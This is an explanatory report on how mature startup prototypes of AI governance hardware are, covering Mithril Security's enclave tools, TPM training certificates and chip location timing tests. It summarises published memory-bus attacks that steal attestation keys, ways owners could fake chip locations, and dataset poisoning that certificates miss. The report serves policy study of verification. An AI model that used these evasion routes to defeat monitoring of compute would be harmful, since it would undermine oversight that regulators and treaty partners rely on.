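# How close startup prototypes of AI governance hardware are to use against real adversaries

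## What the prototypes do, and five questions to ask of them

AI governance hardware produces evidence about how owners use their AI chips. These chips are specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train large AI models and run them for customers. The largest developers keep tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centers. A government that wanted to restrict some kinds of AI work, by domestic law or by treaty, would need to know what the chips are used for, but their owners would resist any check that exposed their models, code or customer data. Several startups and engineering nonprofits are building devices meant to satisfy both sides. Some rely on protected areas inside the processor. Others time signals to estimate where a chip is, seal servers in enclosures that detect intrusion, copy the traffic on network cables, or surround a rack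 with sensors.

Such devices support narrow claims. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a project description from the startup Lucid Computing, gives the example "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". A cluster is a group of connected servers, and inference means running a finished model to answer requests, as opposed to training a new one. Two states that had agreed to stop training larger models for a year, while leaving existing services alone, would want proof of this claim. Other claims concern where the chips are and which model they have loaded.

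*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the state that tries to show its compliance the prover and the state that examines the evidence the verifier. The terms also work for companies and regulators. The prover owns or runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier wants evidence for those claims. Under a treaty, each state would usually be both prover and verifier.

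The sentence about inference contains two claims: that the jobs on the prover's records were inference jobs, and that the cluster ran no unrecorded jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats these as separate goals. Perfect evidence for the first would not establish the second, because a prover could keep accurate records for a hundred servers and train on another one. The paper describes six kinds of evidence that could serve both goals: security features in the chip, network taps (devices that copy traffic on a link for recording or checking), analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. The startups work on the first three, which Baker and colleagues expect to be possible to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress.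 Harack and colleagues take a similar view, rating rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Several of the designs depend on an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Enclaves are useful to a verifier because of attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about its identity or the software it runs. When the machine starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded and signs that hash with a private key stored in the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the one that the agreed software should give. This works only if everything it relies on is sound, such as the chip's design, the factory, the firmware, the storage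 of the key and the agreed software itself. Security engineers call the hardware and software that must work correctly the trusted computing base, and they try to keep it small. A single failure in it can make the attestation unreliable. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if chips attest to their own location, anyone who extracts the private key can fake the location.

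### Why the owner is the likely attacker

Governance hardware, like an electricity meter, is kept by the user it reports on, but more is at stake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a major aim of chip security has been to protect users' privacy against intruders. When a device reports on its user, the user has a reason to break it. Commercial products already include enclaves and protected memory, but these were designed to resist other attackers, and O'Gara and colleagues want engineers to retest them before anyone relies on them for governance.

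The prover has considerable advantages. Its technicians have good reasons to open the racks. It controls the power, cooling and network, can wait for a convenient moment, and can usually buy more of the same equipment. It may also have a strong motive, since covert evasion could bring significant economic or military gains, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A demonstration in which the builder and the host cooperate tests none of this. A red team, a group brought in to attack a system and report what it finds, provides better evidence.

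### The five questions

Five questions help to tell a device that works from a device that would go on working under a hostile owner.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What have the builders released? | Source code, circuit designs, build instructions and test data for the version they demonstrated | Some code, or a paper about the method | An announcement or a video |
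| 2. Who audited it? | Outsiders who chose their own tests and published findings on a named version | A private audit with a public summary, or a certificate for one component | No audit on record |
| 3. Which attackers does the design assume? | A written threat model that gives the attacker's resources and lists the attacks left out | "Secure" or "tamper-proof", with no attacker named | Silence on the subject |
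| 4. Is physical access in scope? | Yes: unlimited access, with spare units to practice on | Only a brief visit, or only remote attack | No mention of it |
| 5. What work ran on the hardware during the test? | Live production work on a real cluster | A simulation, a bench test or an idle rack | No reported test |

The first question is what has been released, because the answers to the others depend on it. "Open source" can refer to any of four things. Source code lets outsiders look for mistakes in the software, and circuit designs let them do the same for the hardware. Build instructions let them turn the source code into the exact program on the device. This matters for attestation, because a signed hash is of little use until someone can produce the same hash from code they have read. Test data lets others check a claimed error rate if it includes raw measurements and not only averages.

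Even a complete release of the design doesn't prove that the device was built to match it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open problem. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a hardware backdoor that researchers made by changing only the doping of the silicon, the trace impurities that set how a transistor behaves. They added no gates and left the layout unchanged, and an inspector with an electron microscope would have had almost no chance of finding the backdoor. Publishing the design does help an attacker too, but this attacker has the device on its own premises and can take it apart, so secrecy mainly keeps out the people who would have reported the flaws.

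"Audit" is a similarly loose word. In a code review, someone reads the code for mistakes. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break the running system for a fixed period, and a clean result means that these attackers failed in that time. Certification means that a laboratory has checked a product against a written standard, so its value depends on how well the standard fits the threat. For cryptographic hardware, the usual US standard is FIPS 140. O'Gara and colleagues suggest standards modeled on its top two levels, with additions for high-performance chips and for side channels, which are leaks through, for example, power draw, timing or radio emissions. A formal proof shows mathematically that a description of a system has a stated property. Within its limits it is the strongest of these methods, but it covers the description and not the physical device. O'Gara and colleagues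 doubt that anyone could prove every component safe under every relevant condition, and would reserve formal proof for the most critical parts.

Who paid for the audit matters, because a builder that commissions a test can limit it to the parts it expects to pass. The version tested also matters, because a review of last year's firmware is poor evidence about a device that has since gained a new network interface. Findings that stay private cannot persuade a suspicious verifier. At Lucid's planned test site, the host institute, not Lucid, will plan the attacks, and the two have agreed to publish the results whatever they are.

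The third question is what the threat model is: who may attack, with what access and resources, and which attacks are left out. RAND's five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, are a common scale for attackers' resources. RAND introduced them in a 2024 report on the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them.

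| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and much more access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
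| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

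The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, so a device that withstood an OC4 attack might not withstand an OC5 one. Which level applies depends on the rule being enforced. A mid-sized company evading a domestic reporting duty might be an OC3 adversary. Scher and Thiergart, writing about treaties, tell readers to imagine well-resourced states, and a state that cheated on an AI treaty for strategic advantage would presumably make the operation a top priority.

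But RAND designed the scale for thieves, and it fits provers imperfectly. Apart from the insiders in OC3, attackers at the three lower levels start with no access to the organization, whereas a prover already has access to the hardware. A company with an OC3 budget and its own racks may therefore manage attacks that an OC4 agency could not carry out from abroad, so physical access needs its own question.

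An attacker may have remote access over a network, brief physical access, as when a technician has an hour alone with a server, or unlimited physical access with spare units to practice on, as a prover normally does. The tools for that last case are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues name scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. Builders describe their defenses in similar terms that mean different things. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone opened it. A tamper-responsive device detects the opening and reacts, for example by erasing its keys. "Tamper-resistant", as O'Gara and colleagues define it, means that tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, and "tamper-proof" means that no relevant attacker could do it at all. Spare units help most against tamper-responsive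 designs, where the first mistake destroys what the attacker wants, because the attacker can make those mistakes in private on the spares.

The last question is what work the hardware was doing. A simulation tests an idea, and a bench test tests a device on its own. An idle rack adds real power and cabling, but only a live production cluster adds the mixture of jobs, failed parts, hurried repairs and software updates in which a monitor has to distinguish cheating from ordinary faults and changes. The practical worry is false alarms. If each monitor raised one every ten years, ten thousand monitors would raise about a thousand a year, or nearly three a day, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that such alerts could interrupt training runs. Placing a device in a production data center does not guarantee a test under these conditions. Lucid's *Lab Access Program* offers researchers space in one in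 Sunnyvale but does not guarantee any GPUs, so a device could spend months there without being tested on an AI workload.

### Attackers who do not want to be caught

No device is likely to stop an OC5 attacker every time, but cryptographers have worked out a weaker guarantee. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who distrust one another but want to compute something jointly from their private data. Earlier theory mostly dealt with either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the rules but snoops, or a malicious one, who may do anything. Protecting against a malicious opponent gives a much stronger guarantee but takes much more computation. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary between the two, an attacker who cheats only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described much of the behavior in business, politics and diplomacy fairly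 well.

Their guarantee depends on a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The honest parties detect cheating with a probability of at least ε times the probability that it would succeed. If ε is one half, a strategy that would always succeed is caught at least half the time. The cheating party may still get what it wanted, because the definition guarantees only a chance of detection. A higher ε takes more work. In one of their protocols, one party sends several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies give an ε of one half and ten give about nine tenths, provided that the parties also split each input into as many pieces as there are copies.

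Cankaya carries the idea over to data centers and states the condition for deterrence as an inequality:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from a violation, the verifier needs a detection chance of just over one in ten to deter it. If the state would lose only twice as much, the chance has to exceed one half. If it would lose less than it hoped to gain, even certain detection would not deter it. Engineers can raise the chance of detection, but the loss from exposure depends on what other states would do about a violation.

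The arrangement has one large advantage for the verifier. Someone guarding a secret has to win every time, whereas here it is the cheat who has to, because a single exposure is enough. Random sampling makes use of this. Let f be the fraction of the prover's records that are false, and let the verifier check n records at random, with a check that never misses a false one. The chance of finding at least one is

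1 − (1 − f)^n

By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,000 checks have the same chance if it falsifies 0.1%. Reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records falsified, so the number grows as cheating becomes rarer but not as the data center gets larger. A violation that needed only a few workloads in a million could require a million or more checks. The formula covers only work that appears in the records.

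Detection also has to be credible. Aumann and Lindell require their protocols to announce cheating only when a party has cheated. In a data center, a hash mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because it may also come from a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya worries that a prover who can blame a malfunction has less to fear, and that a verifier who treats every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes measuring the ordinary sources of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a procedure of increasing disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The steps of that procedure are still undecided.

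The working paper uses a severe threat model, in which the prover is a government acting together with all of its country's companies. The verifier is a rival government, acting with its own companies, that wants to steal the prover's models and data. Both have the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which is harder to catch than a secret training run. The proposed system fingerprints network traffic and relies on recomputation, which means re-running a sample of declared work to see whether it gives the recorded output. It doesn't need a digital chip that both sides trust.

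Cankaya assumes that the parties would continuously watch who enters the data center and what they touch, the cabling of the monitoring devices, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or acoustic emissions. Inspectors would examine random samples of the seals, sensors and analog parts, and would check who made each device. Neither side would rely on a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it closely. Cankaya expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because full assurance against tampering by an attacker of unknown ability is unlikely soon and may never be possible. A startup that offered its hardware as a replacement for inspectors would therefore be promising more than Cankaya expects to be achievable in that time. Scher and Thiergart see an upside in relying on inspectors, because people inside the building can often do the job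 where the technology is not ready.

Cankaya also notes that attackers can rehearse, which complicates the covert model. A state could build a replica of the monitored installation, try its attacks there in secret, and use on the real one only those that worked reliably. Failed rehearsals would not risk detection. The inequality should therefore use the chance of catching a rehearsed attack, which tests against first attempts will overstate. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to get through every layer of defense at once, on every attempt, while the monitors kept producing plausible records. That is a serious obstacle if the layers are independent, but a lone enclosure or chip feature gives the attacker only one defense to rehearse against.

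The model leaves out some attackers. O'Gara and colleagues use an earlier report's classification of settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. In an openly adversarial setting, the attacker doesn't care about being discovered. A state that has already decided to leave an agreement fits this category, and a device used against it has to resist attacks as well as reveal them. The model also leaves out hidden facilities. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the version of the working paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scheme fails if the prover can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but left it out of scope as more political than technical.

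### Five stages from drawing to use

Engineers commonly describe a device's maturity with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale devised by NASA. Level 1 means that a basic principle has been observed, and level 9 means that the device has operated successfully in real missions. The scale measures whether a device works, and in how realistic a setting. That is the right measure for a rocket valve, because nobody is trying to make it fail. But a door lock that had worked reliably for ten years in a busy office could earn the top level even if any competent burglar could pick it in a minute. A readiness level alone would be misleading in the same way for hardware whose owner may want to defeat it.

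The comparison of prototypes below therefore uses its own scale, which is not an official standard. Only the name of the fourth stage is borrowed.

1. Paper design: a document describes the device, perhaps with simulations, but nobody has built it.
2. Bench demonstration: the builders have made a working version and shown it under conditions they control.
3. Bench demonstration attacked by outsiders: people independent of the builders have tried to defeat it and have reported what happened.
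4. Attacked pilot: Lucid's term for a complete system on operating hardware, run with live workloads and tested by outside attackers who publish their results.
5. Adversarial deployment: routine use in facilities whose owner may try to defeat the device and has the means to try.

A device's stage depends on what people have done to it, regardless of how well it held up. A prototype that outsiders have broken is at stage 3, and its builders know more than those whose device nobody has attacked. A device that has been installed in a live data center but never attacked stays at stage 2, though its answer to the fifth question is better. At stage 4, attackers can also target the cabling, the repair routine and the staff. Stage 5 removes the limits that a contract and an end date place on every red team, since a prover may have years.

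Only public evidence can establish which stage a prototype has reached. Builders may hold audits they have not released, and governments may have run secret tests, so "not published" means unknown, not absent. However, a rival state deciding whether to rely on the device could not use an audit it had never seen.

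## Mithril Security's enclave demonstrations

Mithril Security, a Paris startup, tried to build governance tools from security features already on the market. It made two proofs of concept with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. AIGovTool, released in November 2023, was meant to let one organization run another's model without being able to copy it. AICert, presented in July 2024, produced signed records of how a developer had fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on a smaller set of data after its initial training.

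### Leasing a model to an untrusted borrower

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a lease in which a custodian owns a valuable model and a borrower wants to run it on their own machines. The custodian wants guarantees that the borrower cannot read the weights, that the reported usage figures are true, and that the custodian can shut the model down with a switch the borrower cannot remove. The borrower is the prover and the custodian is the verifier. The institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to allies on these terms.

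AIGovTool runs the model in an enclave made with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which encrypt part of a server's memory and shut out the operating system and its administrators. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* gives the sequence, which comes down to six steps:

1. The custodian supplies the enclave software, with no model in it, and starts a server of its own. It sets the number of requests that the borrower's users may make.
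2. The enclave starts on the borrower's machine, contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation.
3. The custodian checks that the signature comes from genuine Intel hardware, that the enclave has loaded the agreed code, and that memory isolation is on.
4. The two sides agree on an encryption key, which on the borrower's machine exists only inside the enclave. The custodian then sends the model.
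5. Before each answer, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether the user has any requests left. Once they run out, the enclave refuses to answer until the custodian allows more.
6. If the custodian turns its server off, approvals stop and so does the model.

The last step is sensible design. The model needs permission to run, so a borrower who disconnects it from the network only shuts it down.

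The signature proves only that a genuine processor loaded a particular program in isolation. The request limit and the off-switch depend on what the program does, so the custodian has to read the code or trust someone who has. It doesn't have to trust the program because it carries Mithril's name. Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), which covers the earlier product on which AIGovTool is based, explains that SGX lets a user accept either any program that a given vendor has signed or only a program with a given hash. Mithril chose the hash because the other check would have made users trust all of its software blindly.

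Even if the whole trusted computing base is sound, the custodian learns how many requests the users made but not what they did with the answers. It also learns nothing about the borrower's other machines, so AIGovTool could not support a claim about a whole cluster.

The demonstration was small. It ran COVIDNet, a neural network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, on a third-generation Intel Xeon, an ordinary server processor with no GPU. Mithril's instructions have users try the tool on rented machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which sit in a building that Microsoft guards. Under the lease, the borrower has physical possession of the machine. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the proof of concept was "not necessarily deployable as is", because processors without GPUs are slow and some hardware attacks still needed a remedy.

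### A certificate for a training run

AICert deals with a different problem, which is that nobody can tell from a model's weights how its developer trained it. Repeating the training doesn't prove it either, because two runs with the same code and data can produce different weights. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) conclude that a trusted system has to record the training as it happens.

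Their system uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of the software a machine loads and signs them on request. The measurements go into registers that programs can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition combines the old value with the new measurement:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. A malicious program that loads late cannot remove the traces of what loaded before it without restarting the machine, which resets the record.

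Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and its *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describe how a certificate comes about:

1. AICert rents a virtual machine on Azure and starts it from a fixed system image. The TPM records the firmware and the operating system as they load.
2. AICert's server program hashes its own security certificate into one register, which ties the user's connection to that machine.
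3. The program fetches the base model, the data and the training settings, and hashes them into a second register.
4. The fine-tuning runs in a container that has no connection to the outside, so it cannot fetch extra data.
5. The program hashes the finished weights into a third register.
6. The cloud provider returns a signed statement of all the register values, and AICert turns it into a certificate.
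7. Anyone who receives the model can run a command that checks the signature and compares the system software with known values. They have to compare the hashes of the inputs and the weights by hand.

The result ties a set of weights to a set of inputs. In Mithril's words, AICert can certify only that "a specific piece of code was executed on some data". It cannot certify that the data were safe. If a developer slipped a hundred poisoned examples into a dataset, the certificate would still be valid, because the developer did train on that dataset. Aguirre and Millet say that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger), but they also list the detection of poisoned models and datasets as unsolved. The first statement holds only if the verifier can read all the code and data and recognize a poisoned example. AICert also can't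 show that the base model is safe, because it records the model's hash but nothing about its history.

AICert reports the amount of computation used in a training run, which a rule might limit. But the figure comes from the training software, and the TPM only shows which software reported it. AICert also identifies some inputs by SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers published a collision (two different files with the same hash) in 2017. A dishonest developer who chooses its own training files could in principle prepare two versions with the same hash, showing the inspector a harmless one and training on a harmful one. A newer hash function would remove that risk.

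A larger limitation is that the TPM in AICert is virtual. Most servers have a physical TPM on the motherboard, but Azure gives its virtual machines a software version, and Mithril says in its trust model that users must trust the cloud provider. That is reasonable when a developer rents its machines, since the provider is a third party with little to gain from helping one customer cheat. But some of the largest developers own their data centers. They would in effect be signing their own certificates, and could forge them without attacking any hardware. A certificate for one run also can't rule out other runs that the developer never certified.

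### What the builders released and who checked it

Mithril did well on the first of the five questions. It published the source code of both tools under a permissive license, with documentation and instructions for reproducing the demonstrations. Its maintenance of the tools has been weaker. The dates of the last changes given below come from an index of open-source projects, which copied the records of Mithril Security's *blindai* (2022), *aigovtool* (2023) and *AICert* (2023) in April and May 2025.

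| | BlindAI | AIGovTool | AICert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running models on private data | Leasing a model | Recording a fine-tuning run |
| Repository created | February 2022 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Last recorded change | March 19, 2024 | November 30, 2023 | June 25, 2024 |
| Hardware | Intel SGX, no GPU | Intel SGX, no GPU | Azure machine with an Nvidia A100 GPU and a virtual TPM |
| Model in the demonstration or sample | Not applicable | COVIDNet | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters |
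| Published outside audit | Quarkslab, 2023 | None | None |

AIGovTool's last recorded change was on the day it was announced. In *Mithril Security Summer Update* (2024), Millet still called it a proof of concept and promised GPU support and other improvements, but the index shows no new code as of April 2025.

The only outside audit concerned BlindAI. Mithril hired Quarkslab, a security firm that had studied SGX before, and the work took 40 days between January and March 2023. Quarkslab's auditors reviewed known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model and tested the server software (Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, 2023). They found one low-severity flaw, which let someone overload the server by sending it several models, and seven weaknesses they classed as informational. None of these exposed users' data. Mithril published the full report with its own replies.

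The audit was narrow, though, covering only version 0.0.2 of a preview and leaving out the client, the program on the user's side that checks the attestation. Goudarzi and colleagues warned that attackers could easily use the client as a way in. This omission is serious for governance because the verifier depends on that check. Mithril created the repositories for AIGovTool and AICert in July 2023, about four months after the audit ended, so Quarkslab cannot have examined the request limit, the off-switch or any part of AICert. The Future of Life Institute's statement that AIGovTool is based on audited software is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AIGovTool itself was audited. Aguirre and Millet were more direct about AICert, writing that no third party had audited it and that its robustness had "yet to be tested".

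Neither tool has a published customer workload. AICert's sample job fine-tunes TinyLlama, a very small language model by current standards, on a test set of about 2,000 examples. Mithril Security's *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI* quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which partnered with Mithril on both projects, and the unnamed head of a health-care startup. The startup head says only that Mithril "appears to offer a solution" to privacy problems. On the public evidence, both tools are at the second of the five stages, bench demonstration.

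Mithril's enclave projects will probably remain demonstrations. Sifted, a news site about European startups, reported in 2025 that H, a Paris company that makes AI agents, had bought Mithril. Charles Kantor, then H's chief executive, told Sifted that H wanted Mithril for its security work and staff. By then, according to The French Tech Journal, Mithril had shifted its attention to LaVague, a tool for automating tasks on websites. Kantor said H did not use Mithril's web-automation technology, but that doesn't establish what happened to AICert.

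AICert looks dormant, though neither company has announced its end. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the latest outside source to mention it, lists it among available products but notes that it was still under development in August 2025 and unfit for production. That note is weak evidence of continuing work, because it cites Mithril's own pages, which had carried the same warning for a long time. The repository had also gone nearly a year without a change when the index last copied it.

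### Three attacks on enclave memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three hardware attacks of the kind the Future of Life Institute had mentioned in 2023, all within a few weeks. In each case, the researchers fitted a small device between a server's processor and its memory modules. All three attacks exploited a trade-off in how current server processors protect memory. The processor encrypts what it stores, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor doesn't fully check that what it reads back is what it last wrote. Earlier versions of SGX had stronger protection, but it worked only for small amounts of memory.

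| Attack | Researchers | Products affected | Outcome | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Access to data in SGX enclaves; false attestation on AMD machines | About $50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Theft of the key that signs attestations | About $1,000 |
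| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Theft of signing keys, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs | Under $1,000 |

SEV-SNP and TDX are newer enclave technologies that protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. In all three cases, the attacker needed to open the server and control its operating system, both of which the server's owner can easily do.

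Even an OC1 attacker could afford the equipment, but the first teams to do this were experts, and a hobbyist could not have matched them in a few days. The cost would not stop any company that owns AI servers.

WireTap is relevant to AIGovTool, which was demonstrated on a generation of Xeon servers that works with DDR4 memory. A borrower with a stolen signing key could run altered software and present it as the agreed enclave. The custodian's check in the third step would succeed, and in the fourth step the custodian would send the model to a program that could save a copy. The borrower would also escape the request limit and the off-switch. Quarkslab raised a related concern in 2023, when it criticized BlindAI for skipping an optional safeguard against an impostor of the SGX component that signs attestations. Mithril replied that the safeguard added nothing measurable, because an impostor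 would lack the signing key and the verifier would notice. That reasoning was sound as long as nobody could extract the key.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings but answered that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their products' threat model. The Battering RAM team thinks a full fix would require redesigning memory encryption, so owners cannot solve the problem with a software update. RAND's August 2025 page quotes a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The three attacks refuted that claim for the leading server products within about two months.

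Intel and AMD treat attackers with physical access to the servers as out of scope, which makes sense for the market they had in mind. A hospital that rents machines from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator working remotely. The enclave protects against these attackers, while the cloud company prevents physical attacks by locking its buildings and watching its technicians. The company would also lose a great deal of business if it were caught spying on customers. A prover that owns the building hires the guards itself, so the attacker Intel and AMD exclude is the one who matters most here. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* gives "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel" as a typical objection to using enclaves this way. That is too harsh as a general verdict, because enclaves still protect the hospital,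 but it is fair when a prover has unsupervised access to its own servers.

### Whether guards and cameras can repair the scheme

Defenders of enclaves can reply that inspectors or cameras could supply the missing protection. All three attacks require a person to open a server and fit a device next to the memory. If that were hard to do unseen, the attestations would regain some value. Nvidia, responding to TEE.fail, also said that physical controls reduce the risk.

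The reply has merit, but it requires more than ordinary data-center security. The verifier has to control the guards and cameras, since the prover's own guards would let its technicians through. Occasional visits are also not enough, because the prover can steal the key and remove the device between visits. Suppose the theft took one day and an inspector opened each server on one random day in every 90. The chance of catching the device in a given server would be about 1.1%, and by Cankaya's inequality the prover would be deterred only if it would lose 90 times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain. Continuous video would work much better, but technicians replace failed memory modules, so the verifier would have to watch every repair and check every new part.

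Monitoring a hall does not stop a prover from buying an identical server, stealing its signing key in a private workshop and using the key to sign for machines in the hall. The verifier can block this by accepting signatures only from processors that it has inspected and listed individually, as Intel's certificates allow. The prover would then have to open every server it wanted to misuse. Battering RAM devices for 1,000 servers would cost only about $50,000, but hiding 1,000 opened servers from cameras and staff would be far harder than hiding one. The list is useful only if monitoring begins before the prover can touch the machines, so it must cover delivery and perhaps the factory.

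The other kinds of evidence that Baker and colleagues describe can also help, and Lucid's planned test site would treat enclaves as one layer among several. A prover with a forged attestation would still have to explain its network traffic and power use. If the attestation showed light use of a small model while the rack drew full power for a month, the verifier would have grounds to investigate. These checks work best against large, prolonged violations. They would do little against a prover who used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, since the traffic and power draw might look normal.

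Layered evidence would do even less for the custodian in AIGovTool. It can reveal a false claim about how a machine is being used, and the verifier can then demand that the use stop. But the borrower needs to copy the model's weights only once, and discovering the theft later doesn't undo it. The custodian could hope that fear of exposure would deter the borrower, but a model valuable enough to need an enclave is also very tempting to steal. Protecting the weights would take a defense that acts during the intrusion, such as an enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens the server.

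## Checking where a chip is: timing tests and GPU fingerprints

Checking where a chip is located is simpler than checking what it is running, and a verifier can do part of it remotely. Demand for location checks comes mainly from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

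Satellite positioning can't reliably show where a chip is, because its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Methods that infer a location from internet addresses, cell towers or nearby wireless networks are no more secure. IAPS recommends timing the chip's replies instead.

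### How a timing test works

The test depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The verifier sets up landmarks, which are servers in known places, and checks a chip in five steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
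4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle around the landmark.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

Because the number is new, the owner cannot record the answer in advance. The signature prevents another computer near the landmark from answering in the chip's place.

The signal has to go out and come back, so the distance d is at most the signal speed v times half the round-trip time t:

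d ≤ v × t/2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 km in a vacuum. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away at fiber speed or 1,500 km away at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A careful verifier uses the larger figure, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, because no signal can travel faster. Most internet traffic goes through fiber, but an owner could set up a radio or satellite link, and radio waves travel through air at almost that speed. With such a link, a chip 1,300 km away could reply in about 9 milliseconds, and a verifier who had assumed fiber would wrongly place it within 900 km.

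But chips often fail the stricter test even when they are where their owners say they are, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In one example from IAPS, a packet sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, traveled 11,050 km by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. After trying the method on real network timings, IAPS thought that chips close to a landmark might fail to prove their proximity more than half the time.

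A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may have been congested or the owner may have delayed the reply. If a chip 50 km from a landmark takes 40 milliseconds to answer, the circle of possible locations has a radius of 6,000 km. The test can rule places out, but an owner who has moved a chip somewhere forbidden can always avoid revealing it by answering slowly. The verifier therefore has to make owners prove where their chips are, and treat a missing proof as a reason to inspect. That is tolerable only if honest owners can usually pass, which requires landmarks close to their data centers.

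How close the chip must be to the landmark depends on the nearest forbidden place. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Kaliningrad in Russia is only about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about two thirds of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign.

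Some methods get more precise results by comparing a chip's delays with those typical of each region. IAPS cites recent ones with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. But in the doctoral thesis *Internet Location Verification*, Abdou (2018) showed that people could evade the leading delay-based techniques of the time by lengthening or shortening the delays. A chip's owner can shorten them, for example, by leasing dark fiber, cable that carries no other traffic, so that replies arrive sooner than the verifier's model predicts. The vacuum limit is less precise, but leasing dark fiber doesn't affect it.

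### Mistakes, smuggling and evasion by states

How strong a location check has to be depends on who might try to deceive the verifier. The easiest case is accidental misreporting, as when a company moves servers and forgets to update its inventory. Almost any method will do there, because nobody is trying to cheat. IAPS would accept even GPS from a company that has little to gain by cheating and is very afraid of being caught.

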